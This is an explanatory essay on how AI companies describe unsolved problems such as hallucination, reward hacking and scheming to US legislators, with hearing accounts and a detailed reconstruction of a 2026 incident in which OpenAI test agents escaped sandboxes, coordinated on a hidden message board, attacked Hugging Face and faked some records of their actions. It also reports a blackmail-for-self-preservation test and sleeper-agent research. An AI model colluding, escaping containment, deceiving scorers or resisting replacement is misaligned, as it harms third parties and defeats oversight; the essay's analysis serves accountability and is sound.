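# How AI companies describe unsolved technical problems to legislators, and why it matters

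## The technical problems and the ways legislators hear about them

AI systems sometimes invent facts, deceive their users or break out of the tests their developers set. When legislators ask about such a failure, the developer often replies that it comes from a technical problem that no company yet knows how to solve. This reply, the open-problem framing, affects whom legislators hold responsible and what they expect a safety standard to achieve.

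Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls it the biggest congressional hearing on AI since President Trump's return to office. Senator Amy Klobuchar cited a New York Times report that AI "hallucinations", in which a model generates incorrect or misleading results, were getting worse. She asked which standards or metrics OpenAI used to check that its training data and its models' outputs were correct. According to a rough transcript from Klobuchar's office, Altman answered that hallucinations were getting much better, that "we have not solved the problem entirely yet", and that "as an industry, we've made pretty remarkable progress". He mentioned that OpenAI's models cite sources, but he named no standard or metric, and Klobuchar moved on to another subject.

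Altman was probably right about the trend. By February 2026 an international panel of scientists had also concluded that hallucinations were becoming less common, according to a press release carried by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But Klobuchar had asked how one company measures its own products, and most of the answer concerned the progress of the whole field, so the committee learned nothing new about OpenAI's error rates. This may not have been deliberate. Senators question witnesses for a few minutes each, and an executive may not remember test figures.

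### Why developers cannot write the failures out

A programmer who finds a fault in ordinary software can look for the line of code responsible and rewrite it, but large AI models have no such line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, explains why. Developers show a model very large amounts of text or images, and each time it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. What the model learns is spread across those weights, and developers find out how it behaves largely by testing it. The experts write that developers "cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit". Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* that building a model is more like growing something than designing it. The comparison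 can mislead, because developers still choose the training data, the behaviour they reward, the tests they run and the computers a model can access.

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A birthday that appears only once in that text follows no pattern the model could learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of them wrong. In the second stage, developers refine the model, often to improve its test scores. Most tests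 give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. The researchers write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious" and propose that the field change its scoring so that tests stop penalising admissions of uncertainty.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. Reward hacking means completing a task in an unintended way that still earns a high score. For example, a coding model asked to fix a bug is reward hacking if it searches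 the project's files for the fix that human programmers later made and copies it.

To be scheming, a model must also knowingly deceive people while pursuing a goal they did not give it. For example, a model would be scheming if it deliberately failed a test so that its developers would not restrict it, then reported that it had done its best. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of advanced models, run with the evaluation company Apollo Research. In a hearing, "the AI lied" can refer to any of these failures. But a model that guesses a birthday isn't hiding a plan, and a fix for hallucination might not reduce scheming.

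Researchers have also developed ways to examine more than a model's answers. Interpretability research studies the model's internal workings, for example to check whether they match the reasoning the model gives its user. A simpler method is to monitor the model's written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a person or another AI system reads those steps for signs of trouble. After OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, in July 2026, Axios reported that investigators had found a passage in which one agent noted that the attack was outside its task and then wrote "peers doing it. We should continue".

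*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written jointly by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among others, presents chain-of-thought monitoring as a unique opportunity for AI safety. In a post on reasoning models, OpenAI says their reasoning is generally easy to monitor today but warns that this could break down. Good behaviour in ordinary tests has also become weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a capacity called evaluation awareness.

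### What companies must disclose to legislators

How much of this a legislator learns depends partly on the channel. Executives run the greatest legal risk when they testify under oath. A sworn witness who wilfully gives a committee false testimony on a material matter commits perjury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide for members and their staff. Committees take most statements unsworn, but a separate federal law still prohibits false statements in a committee's investigation or review, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Congress cannot prosecute either offence itself, so it refers cases to the Justice Department, which decides whether to act.

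Both laws punish false statements, but neither requires a witness to volunteer information that nobody has asked for. A general, accurate remark about the industry carries almost no legal risk. A committee needs a subpoena to get internal documents from an unwilling company. Anyone who corruptly withholds or destroys documents during a committee inquiry may also be guilty of obstruction.

Companies have more control over written statements, because they draft them in advance and pick the topics. Altman submitted one for the May hearing (*Testimony of Sam Altman*, 2025). He then told the senators that it covered the basics, set his script aside and talked about growing up with computers in St. Louis.

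Letters are the weakest formal tool, especially for the minority party. Individual members may investigate on their own, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they generally cannot issue subpoenas. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that minority members cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena. When a House committee does hold a hearing, however, its minority members can call witnesses of their own choosing.

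Both companies answered the letters, but neither released the logs the members had requested, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the effort, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

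A letter from the majority carries more weight because the majority controls the committees that can follow it with a subpoena. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face incident (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. House Democrats could then use subpoenas to demand answers to the questions that the companies left unanswered in August.

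Published reports reach far more people than letters do, but companies mostly decide what goes into them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such efforts as largely voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them, and notes that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Outsiders can check even less about private meetings, since they learn little beyond what the participants choose to repeat. After Altman met House Speaker Mike Johnson in June 2026, Johnson called the meeting very good and productive.

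### Four claims inside the framing

The open-problem framing often comes as a single sentence, but it can contain four separate claims:

1. The unsolved claim: no known method solves the root problem, meaning the underlying technical question, such as how to train a model that never deceives.
2. The shared claim: every developer has the problem.
3. The cause claim: the root problem caused the failure at hand.
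4. The no-fault claim: therefore no single company is at fault.

Speakers seldom state all of these claims. In his reply to Klobuchar, Altman said openly that the problem was unsolved, and he came close to saying that other companies shared it when he used the words "as an industry". He had no particular incident to explain, so he had no reason to discuss cause or fault.

Each claim requires different evidence. Published research can support or undermine the unsolved claim, and tests of many companies' models can support or undermine the shared claim. An investigator needs the incident logs to check the cause claim. The no-fault claim depends on what the company knew and which safeguards it had. A safeguard is a measure that limits harm while the root problem is unsolved, such as monitoring, isolating the model from other computers or stopping a run. The company holds much of the evidence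 about cause and fault, and it can describe the state of the science through any channel without releasing that evidence.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has ninety days to return a coat, when the shop allows thirty. Assume that no method fully prevents hallucination and that every developer's models hallucinate, so the unsolved and shared claims are true. If the shop's staff had loaded an old returns policy and the chatbot repeated it accurately, the cause claim is false because hallucination played no part, and the no-fault claim is false because the staff made the mistake. If instead the chatbot made up the figure, but the shop had saved money by switching off a working tool that compares answers with the policy, the cause claim is at least partly true and the no-fault claim is still false.

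Real tests show a similar gap between a model's tendencies and the harm that follows from them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave difficult programming tasks to models from several developers inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no network access. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, which supports the claim that developers share this problem. Some also probed the sandbox itself, but no outside company was harmed because the isolation worked. The models differed in how often they tried to cheat and how far they went. A developer whose models cheat far more than a rival's can truthfully say that everyone has the problem, but it still needs to explain why its own models cheat more.

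Rep. Greg Casar's criticism of OpenAI is also about isolation. His office says the company's reply revealed "improper sandboxing" and errors in third-party software. If that is correct, the cause claim only partly explains the Hugging Face incident, and better alignment research was not the only thing that could have prevented it. Hawley called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. He was objecting to a human decision, and his objection would stand even if nobody could have trained the model to behave better.

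Gui's experiment provides limited evidence about OpenAI. It included none of the company's models, and it confined the models it did test to reading files, whereas developers who want to know what an agent can do in realistic conditions may have to give it more access. Isolation can also fail without negligence if an agent finds an unknown flaw in the sandbox. A company that had used every reasonable safeguard and still suffered such a breach could make all four claims truthfully.

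## What companies told legislators from 2023 to 2025

### Requests for regulation in 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that wanted to discuss what rules AI needed. His written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), includes a short passage on accuracy. He explained that the models predict likely words instead of looking answers up, and that the most likely words are sometimes wrong. He wrote that reducing inaccurate answers was "an active research question that we and other AI labs are working on", and he was optimistic about the techniques for doing it.

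Those few words contain both the unsolved claim and the shared claim. Altman also said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The figure came from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4, and because it was a relative improvement, senators couldn't tell from it how often either model was wrong. He offered less two years later, when Senator Klobuchar asked him for a metric.

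Altman admitted that OpenAI could not anticipate every failure before release, and he argued that it had to learn from real use. This means users run into some failures first. He also asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability, with internal and external testing before release and publication of the results.

IBM described the technology differently at the same hearing. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, wrote that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". She was arguing against a proposed six-month pause in development, and she wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions, rather than the technology itself. Admitting that a problem was unsolved did not mean resisting regulation in 2023, since the company that described an open research question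 suggested licences, while IBM, which said solutions existed, asked for narrower rules.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further before the same subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), he described the company's safety measures for a newly launched model as "still far from perfect". He made larger admissions in his policy recommendations. He wrote that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy and much less developed than testing for aircraft or cars, and that developers could not easily find out everything a model might do wrong without releasing it widely. He also referred to "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized".

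That last phrase implies that even a careful developer may fail, so it could have served as a no-fault claim prepared in advance. Amodei instead concluded that new models should have to pass safety tests during development and again before release, including tests of whether a system could escape control. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome".

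Passing a test under this proposal would mean little if nobody knew how to write a good one, so Amodei also proposed funding research on measurement through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. He hoped strict standards would lead companies to compete to be the first able to deploy safely. Most of his testimony, however, concerned people misusing AI, above all to make biological weapons. He thought the long-term risk of losing control of AI was too abstract to legislate on directly and suggested approaching it through more imminent risks.

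### What outsiders and former staff told the Senate

People outside the companies also told senators that the problem was unsolved. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, told the July hearing that his research over the past decade had focused on how people can keep power over machines that will eventually be more powerful than they are. In November 2023 Malo Bourgon gave a statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and invited experts. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement*, called alignment a problem that "humanity is nowhere near solving" and said it might take generations of research. He considered human extinction the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI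 before solving it.

Altman's optimism and Bourgon's pessimism are compatible because they were describing different problems. Altman was talking about factual errors in a chatbot already in use, while Bourgon was talking about the goals of systems that nobody had yet built. Bourgon also said that existing systems posed no existential threat. A senator who heard both men talk about "AI safety" could easily have missed the difference. Bourgon's forecast was also his institute's own judgement, and Helen Toner told the Senate the following year that experts in the field "disagree wildly on what to expect".

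In line with his forecast, he asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI development, mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, and an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. He also wrote that the executive order President Biden had just issued discouraged testing, because it required developers to report test results but did not require them to run tests.

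Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, testified before the Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that discussions inside AI companies and in Washington differed most on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human. She said policymakers often dismissed AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many people at the leading companies expected it within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many of the same people, she wrote, thought it could be extremely dangerous. She called existing safety methods "bandaids, not fundamental fixes".

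She then described how companies in policy debates often argued that it was too early to regulate AI because the science of making it safe was so young, but kept building more capable systems. She objected that this was inconsistent, since science too immature to support a rule may also be too immature to support a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

A company could reply that a bad law is hard to repeal, while a company can correct or withdraw a bad product. This argument is reasonable for errors that do little damage before someone notices them, but weaker for severe or irreversible harm. It also does not address most of what Toner requested, which included disclosure by developers, independent audits, whistleblower protections and clearer liability rules. Congress could adopt all of these while alignment remains unsolved.

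Toner did not name the companies that made this argument, and neither Altman nor Amodei had made it in his written testimony in 2023. Her fellow witness William Saunders spoke specifically about OpenAI, where he had worked on alignment research for three years. According to the hearing transcript, he told the senators that "no one knows how to ensure" that AGI systems will be safe and controlled, but he still blamed OpenAI for its own decisions. He said the team responsible for the problem no longer existed and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He also said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal its most advanced models.

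The security allegation matters because a company can restrict employees' access to files without a breakthrough in alignment. Saunders testified under oath, but he was one former employee who had left in protest, and no OpenAI executive was on the panel to answer him.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that Altman had described an earlier version of the technology to him in private and assured him that safeguards and "red teams", people who attack a system to find its faults, would prevent the dangers. Only Blumenthal's account of that conversation is public. If his account is accurate, Altman promised more in private than in his written testimony, where he said that OpenAI could not foresee every failure.

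### Altman and Clark in 2025

Altman's requests had changed by 8 May 2025. At that day's Senate Commerce hearing, he told Klobuchar that the industry had not entirely solved hallucination. He also said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", Lima-Strong reported. Asked whether NIST should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it", and added that it could be helpful.

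The details may explain some of this difference. His 2023 proposal covered only models above a threshold, and a company can support testing while opposing a particular law that requires it. But he had also suggested licensing the release of those models, which would have given the government a say before the public got access. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with his answers in 2025.

Altman based his opposition on concern about competition rather than on the unsolved problem. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The hearing encouraged this focus. It was called "Winning the AI Race", and its chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, opened it by attacking testing regimes and official guidance documents. The remarks Lima-Strong highlighted do not include an argument Altman could have made, that vetting would fail because nobody knows how to test for hallucination or deception.

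Seven weeks later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a House committee about an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). Researchers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. These implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair in an attempt to preserve itself.

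Clark immediately added that "models from every major AI lab exhibit similar behaviors when tested". This claim is more precise than Altman's remarks about the industry, and other researchers can check it by running the same scenario on other models. But his testimony did not say how often Claude or its rivals behaved this way. There had been no accident, so he made no claim about what caused one. He stressed that the scenario was extreme and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world.

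The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studies competition with that party, and Clark tailored the finding to this subject. He said the United States could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Rep. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried about a computer that could turn on him. Clark told him that he shouldn't be, because AI companies do this research, publish it openly and increasingly work on it with the government.

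Publication lets legislators learn that a model attempts blackmail, but it does not prevent the attempts. Clark's answer supports the narrower conclusion that American developers were likely to discover and disclose such behaviour. He deserves some credit, since Dunn could not have asked about the experiments if Clark's company had kept them secret.

Another part of his testimony shows how the same technical difficulty can support opposite policies. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a developer could train a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular word or phrase triggers different behaviour. Clark told Dunn that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test an outside model for this. In the hearing he presented that as a reason to be wary of Chinese models, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better." In writing, Clark added that the difficulty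 of testing "underscores a need for trust in AI model developers". He was contrasting American companies, which had published safety policies, with China's DeepSeek, which had not. But tests can miss hidden behaviour in American models too, so a legislator might instead conclude that outsiders need to inspect how a company trained its model.

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, then asked whether certain high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks, even if these only verified that a company met its own standards. Clark said it was "too early" because experts first had to design and agree on tests, ideally within a year. This is close to the argument that Toner had attributed to the industry nine months earlier. His answer addresses only part of Khanna's question, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its own written policy even if no one has agreed on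 a test for deception.

Clark asked for a federal framework built on transparency and for more government capacity to test models, and he wanted states to remain free to pass their own laws if Congress did nothing. In *Questions for the Record* (2025), which Anthropic submitted in September, he asked Congress to give permanent legal authority to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the testing body inside NIST. Anthropic already let the centre test its models before release, but under a voluntary agreement that left every release decision to the company.

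### Google's replies about Gemma

At a Senate Commerce hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, confronted Markham Erickson, a Google vice president for government affairs, about false criminal allegations generated by Gemma, Google's set of small AI models that developers can download and adapt. Gemma had generated text falsely stating that someone had accused the conservative activist Robby Starbuck of child rape and that Blackburn had defended him, along with fake news articles to support the story.

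Senator Marsha Blackburn asked what Google had put into the training to cause this. "It's well known that LLMs [large language models] will hallucinate," Erickson replied. "It's a known issue." He said that Google worked hard to reduce hallucinations but that he did not know these examples. Blackburn told him to shut the model down. The exchange appears in *Blackburn Eviscerates Meta for Lobbying Against Kids Online Safety Act* (2025), from her office.

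The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a second fabrication. When asked whether anyone had accused Blackburn of rape, Gemma had invented an accusation, with links to articles that did not exist. She mainly asked where the falsehood came from (the training data, later fine-tuning or the way the model produced its answers), which tests and filters should have caught it, and why they had failed.

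Karan Bhatia, also a Google vice president, answered on 6 November. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) quotes him as writing that the hallucinations were "technical issues common to large-language models impacting users across the political spectrum". He suggested that Blackburn could see this by entering a different name. He added that problems arise when consumers use small open models that are "not designed to be factual assistants" or enter a misleading premise.

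Together, Erickson and Bhatia came closer to making all four claims than any other company witness of the period. Erickson presented hallucination as something that language models simply do. Bhatia said that other models shared the problem and that it had caused these falsehoods. He also put part of the responsibility on people who used the wrong model or asked the wrong question, though he did not say outright that Google was blameless. Blaming the question fits Blackburn's case badly, because she had only asked whether an accusation existed and had supplied no false premise.

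His reply was stronger on political bias. If Gemma also invents crimes by liberals and by people with no known politics, hallucination can explain the result without any prejudice against conservatives. Ruling out a difference in frequency would require testing many names many times, and Blackburn's letters gave two examples. Calling the output a hallucination identifies the type of error but does not explain why no filter caught it, and neither do the passages that Axios quoted.

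In a second letter, sent on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) reported that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. She concluded that the harm was "neither inevitable nor inherent to the technology" and had resulted from Google's design and deployment choices. Gemini's response is good evidence that Google could offer a product that handled her question properly. It does not show that Gemini never invents accusations, or that Google could make a small downloadable model equally reliable. Blackburn also wrote that Google had called such outputs unavoidable, but in the words Axios quoted, Bhatia called them common, which is a weaker claim.

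Google's response is better evidence about fault. After the complaint, it removed Gemma from AI Studio, its online tool for trying out models. Doing so required no progress on hallucination, so if Google thought the model unsuitable for factual questions from consumers, it could have restricted access earlier. The removal also did not affect the copies that developers already had. Blackburn wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. Because developers keep their copies, a company cannot rely on correcting a downloadable model after release.

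Blackburn twice demanded that Google shut down its AI until the company could control it. No known method eliminates hallucination, so her demand, taken literally, would close every chatbot on the market. Erickson's answer helped prompt the demand, because he had described hallucination as a general property of the technology and gave her no error rate, filter or access rule that she could have asked Google to improve.

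### What changed over the three years

The companies became more specific about failures. In their 2023 written testimony, Altman discussed inaccurate answers and Amodei discussed misuse and the general difficulty of control, but neither described a model deliberately acting against the people it worked for. In 2025, Clark described a model doing this and named it, partly because Anthropic had by then observed the behavior in an experiment.

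Anthropic's witnesses also became more reassuring about whether safety would slow the industry. Amodei had warned in 2023 that adequate safety standards might do so. Clark told Rep. Dusty Johnson in 2025 that "so far, we do not see there being a tradeoff" between safety and speed, and he compared safety in AI to airbags, which help to sell cars. But later in the same hearing, he told Khanna that mandatory checks raised the challenge of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible. Altman's position on hallucination barely changed, and in both years he said that the problem remained but that progress was good.

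The clearest change was in what the companies requested. OpenAI went from suggesting licences to opposing required vetting, and Anthropic went from asking for tests that every new model must pass to calling mandatory outside checks premature. Amodei had already put control of the chip supply first among his recommendations in 2023, so it would be wrong to say that Anthropic replaced safety with competition against China. Chhabra (2025) repeated that priority in December 2025, when he told senators on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor in China's progress.

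A handful of statements from four companies is too small a record to establish a trend across the industry, and Altman is the only executive who appears at two of the hearings. The occasions also differed. Amodei spoke to senators interested in licensing, Altman's second hearing was about winning a race, and Clark spoke to a committee set up to study China. Google made a claim about the cause because, unlike the others, it had an incident to explain. The changes in policy did not last either, since leading developers asked for binding rules again in 2026.

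## How OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident to Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain why its own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, whereas Google had only a few false sentences to explain. OpenAI later published a long technical report, let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning, and replied to a letter from House members. This makes the incident the best-documented case of the open-problem framing.

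### Three warnings before the intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents could all reach a shared service for installing software. During earlier training runs, some agents had begun leaving messages for one another there. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the first of these messages to 12 May, when an agent asked others for a file it needed for its task.

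Three warnings followed. Around 26 May, when agents first used the shared service to reach the internet without permission, an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board and saw some of this internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down the shared service, staff investigating another alert found that agents had taken administrator control of it.

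This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, saying it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI began shutting down the tests after an alert about its own systems, which the agents had also attacked. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and told the public the next day.

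The number of agents became public only in late August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wrote that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave no such figure in its own report but confirmed the 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Most of the agents on the board ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about a tenth ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

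OpenAI later wrote that the leaders responsible for responding on 5 July did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. But by the company's own account, staff had connected the board to an ExploitGym run eight days earlier. The staff on call may have had an understandable reason to let the run continue, since agents in a hacking test are bound to do things that look like an attack.

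The restart on 7 July is harder to defend because OpenAI knew by then that its agents had seized control of an internal service. In the company's favour, it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents got out again through one it had not known about.

### From a security incident to a "warning shot"

OpenAI at first described the incident as a security problem. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) used "security incident" in the headline and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". Altman called it "a significant security incident" on social media, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. The company listed five actions it was taking, most of them about infrastructure and software flaws, and mentioned alignment only in the fifth.

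The same announcement ended with a statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Delangue was arguing for wide access to AI tools for people who defend computer systems. But he, the head of the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, was also the first person to publicly present the incident as a problem that no single company could solve.

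OpenAI soon described the incident in broader terms. On 24 July a spokesperson said that it "marks an important moment for AI safety", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the company was still investigating. In early August two OpenAI employees revealed at Black Hat, a security conference, that the message board existed. They also disclosed that a similar incident had occurred inside the company days before the attack, SC Media (2026) reported.

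By 26 August misalignment had become a central part of OpenAI's explanation. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and wrote that the events pointed to risks that "will require the attention of the whole industry". Fortune had used the same image five weeks earlier in the headline *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). In the technical report, published the same day as its own article, OpenAI extended the lessons to "the entire AI industry". It called reward hacking "a long-standing problem for the AI research community" and wrote that all current leading models do it.

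In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue". It had since concluded that the models attacked Hugging Face because they resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

The two descriptions lead legislators to different questions, because a security incident suggests weak access controls and faulty software that a company can repair, while misalignment suggests a research problem that every developer has. OpenAI had good grounds for changing its account, because the agents' written reasoning showed that no human had directed the attack. The new account was less comfortable in one respect, since it meant that the company's own models had acted against its intentions.

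OpenAI described the incident differently in different places, even on the same day. In the technical report, it called the behaviour misalignment in "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". In the accompanying post, it said to expect comparable capabilities elsewhere soon. Both can be true if the circumstances were unusual but the underlying abilities are spreading. Still, a legislator who read only the technical report might worry less about a repeat than one who read only the post.

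### What OpenAI accepted as its own failure

Of the four claims in the open-problem framing, the August documents contain the shared claim outright and the unsolved claim in qualified form. OpenAI wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed but that some still slipped through. The documents also contain the cause claim, because OpenAI named cheating on tasks as a primary driver of the attack.

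OpenAI acknowledged that "this incident should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed. It also disclosed that its chain-of-thought monitors had not covered these tests, and estimated that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

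OpenAI was slightly less direct in the technical report than in the post. In the post it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it used almost the same sentence with "could" in place of "should". "Could" means only that staff had the chance to respond earlier, not that they ought to have, so the post is the better source to quote for OpenAI's admission.

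The company also traced much of the behaviour to its own training. In one case it asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also believes the agents learned to seek one another out because it had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks.

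This complicates the claim about what caused the attack. Every developer may struggle with reward hacking, but the habits that drove this attack came partly from rewards that OpenAI gave by mistake. OpenAI pointed out that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task works as intended. That is a reasonable explanation for why some faulty tasks got through, but it doesn't establish how much the company had done to find them before July.

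The test itself added to the pressure. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible. OpenAI gave the agents far more time to reason than it gives the versions its customers use, and the agents that reasoned longest were more likely to end up on the board. The models also rarely gave up. That persistence is useful in a product, but it is dangerous when an agent has no legitimate way to finish its task.

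OpenAI published the reasoning of some agents that found the board, recognised the activity as unethical and left. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. These examples suggest that the models could often tell the attack was wrong, but that their training did not make them reliably act on that judgement.

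### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They first planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but worked there for six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

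Wijk and colleagues corrected part of OpenAI's first account. In July the company had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The researchers concluded that they did so mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to generate the answer for any task. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI included this finding in its August post and added that the attack had not raised the agents' scores.

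The researchers also looked for deception and found that agents in about 7% of the transcripts had successfully faked some of the records of their own actions. All the examples they noticed were small experiments. When agents gave a reason for such tampering, the stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, and the researchers saw no agent describe it as a way to fool people. The behaviour was dishonest, but it is weaker evidence of a plan against human oversight than a summary such as "the agents falsified their logs" suggests.

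The researchers described the limits of these findings in detail. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Much of this work used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They could not question the other model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their data left out a small part of the agents' communication, and they may have missed more sophisticated faking.

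OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. This concern affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

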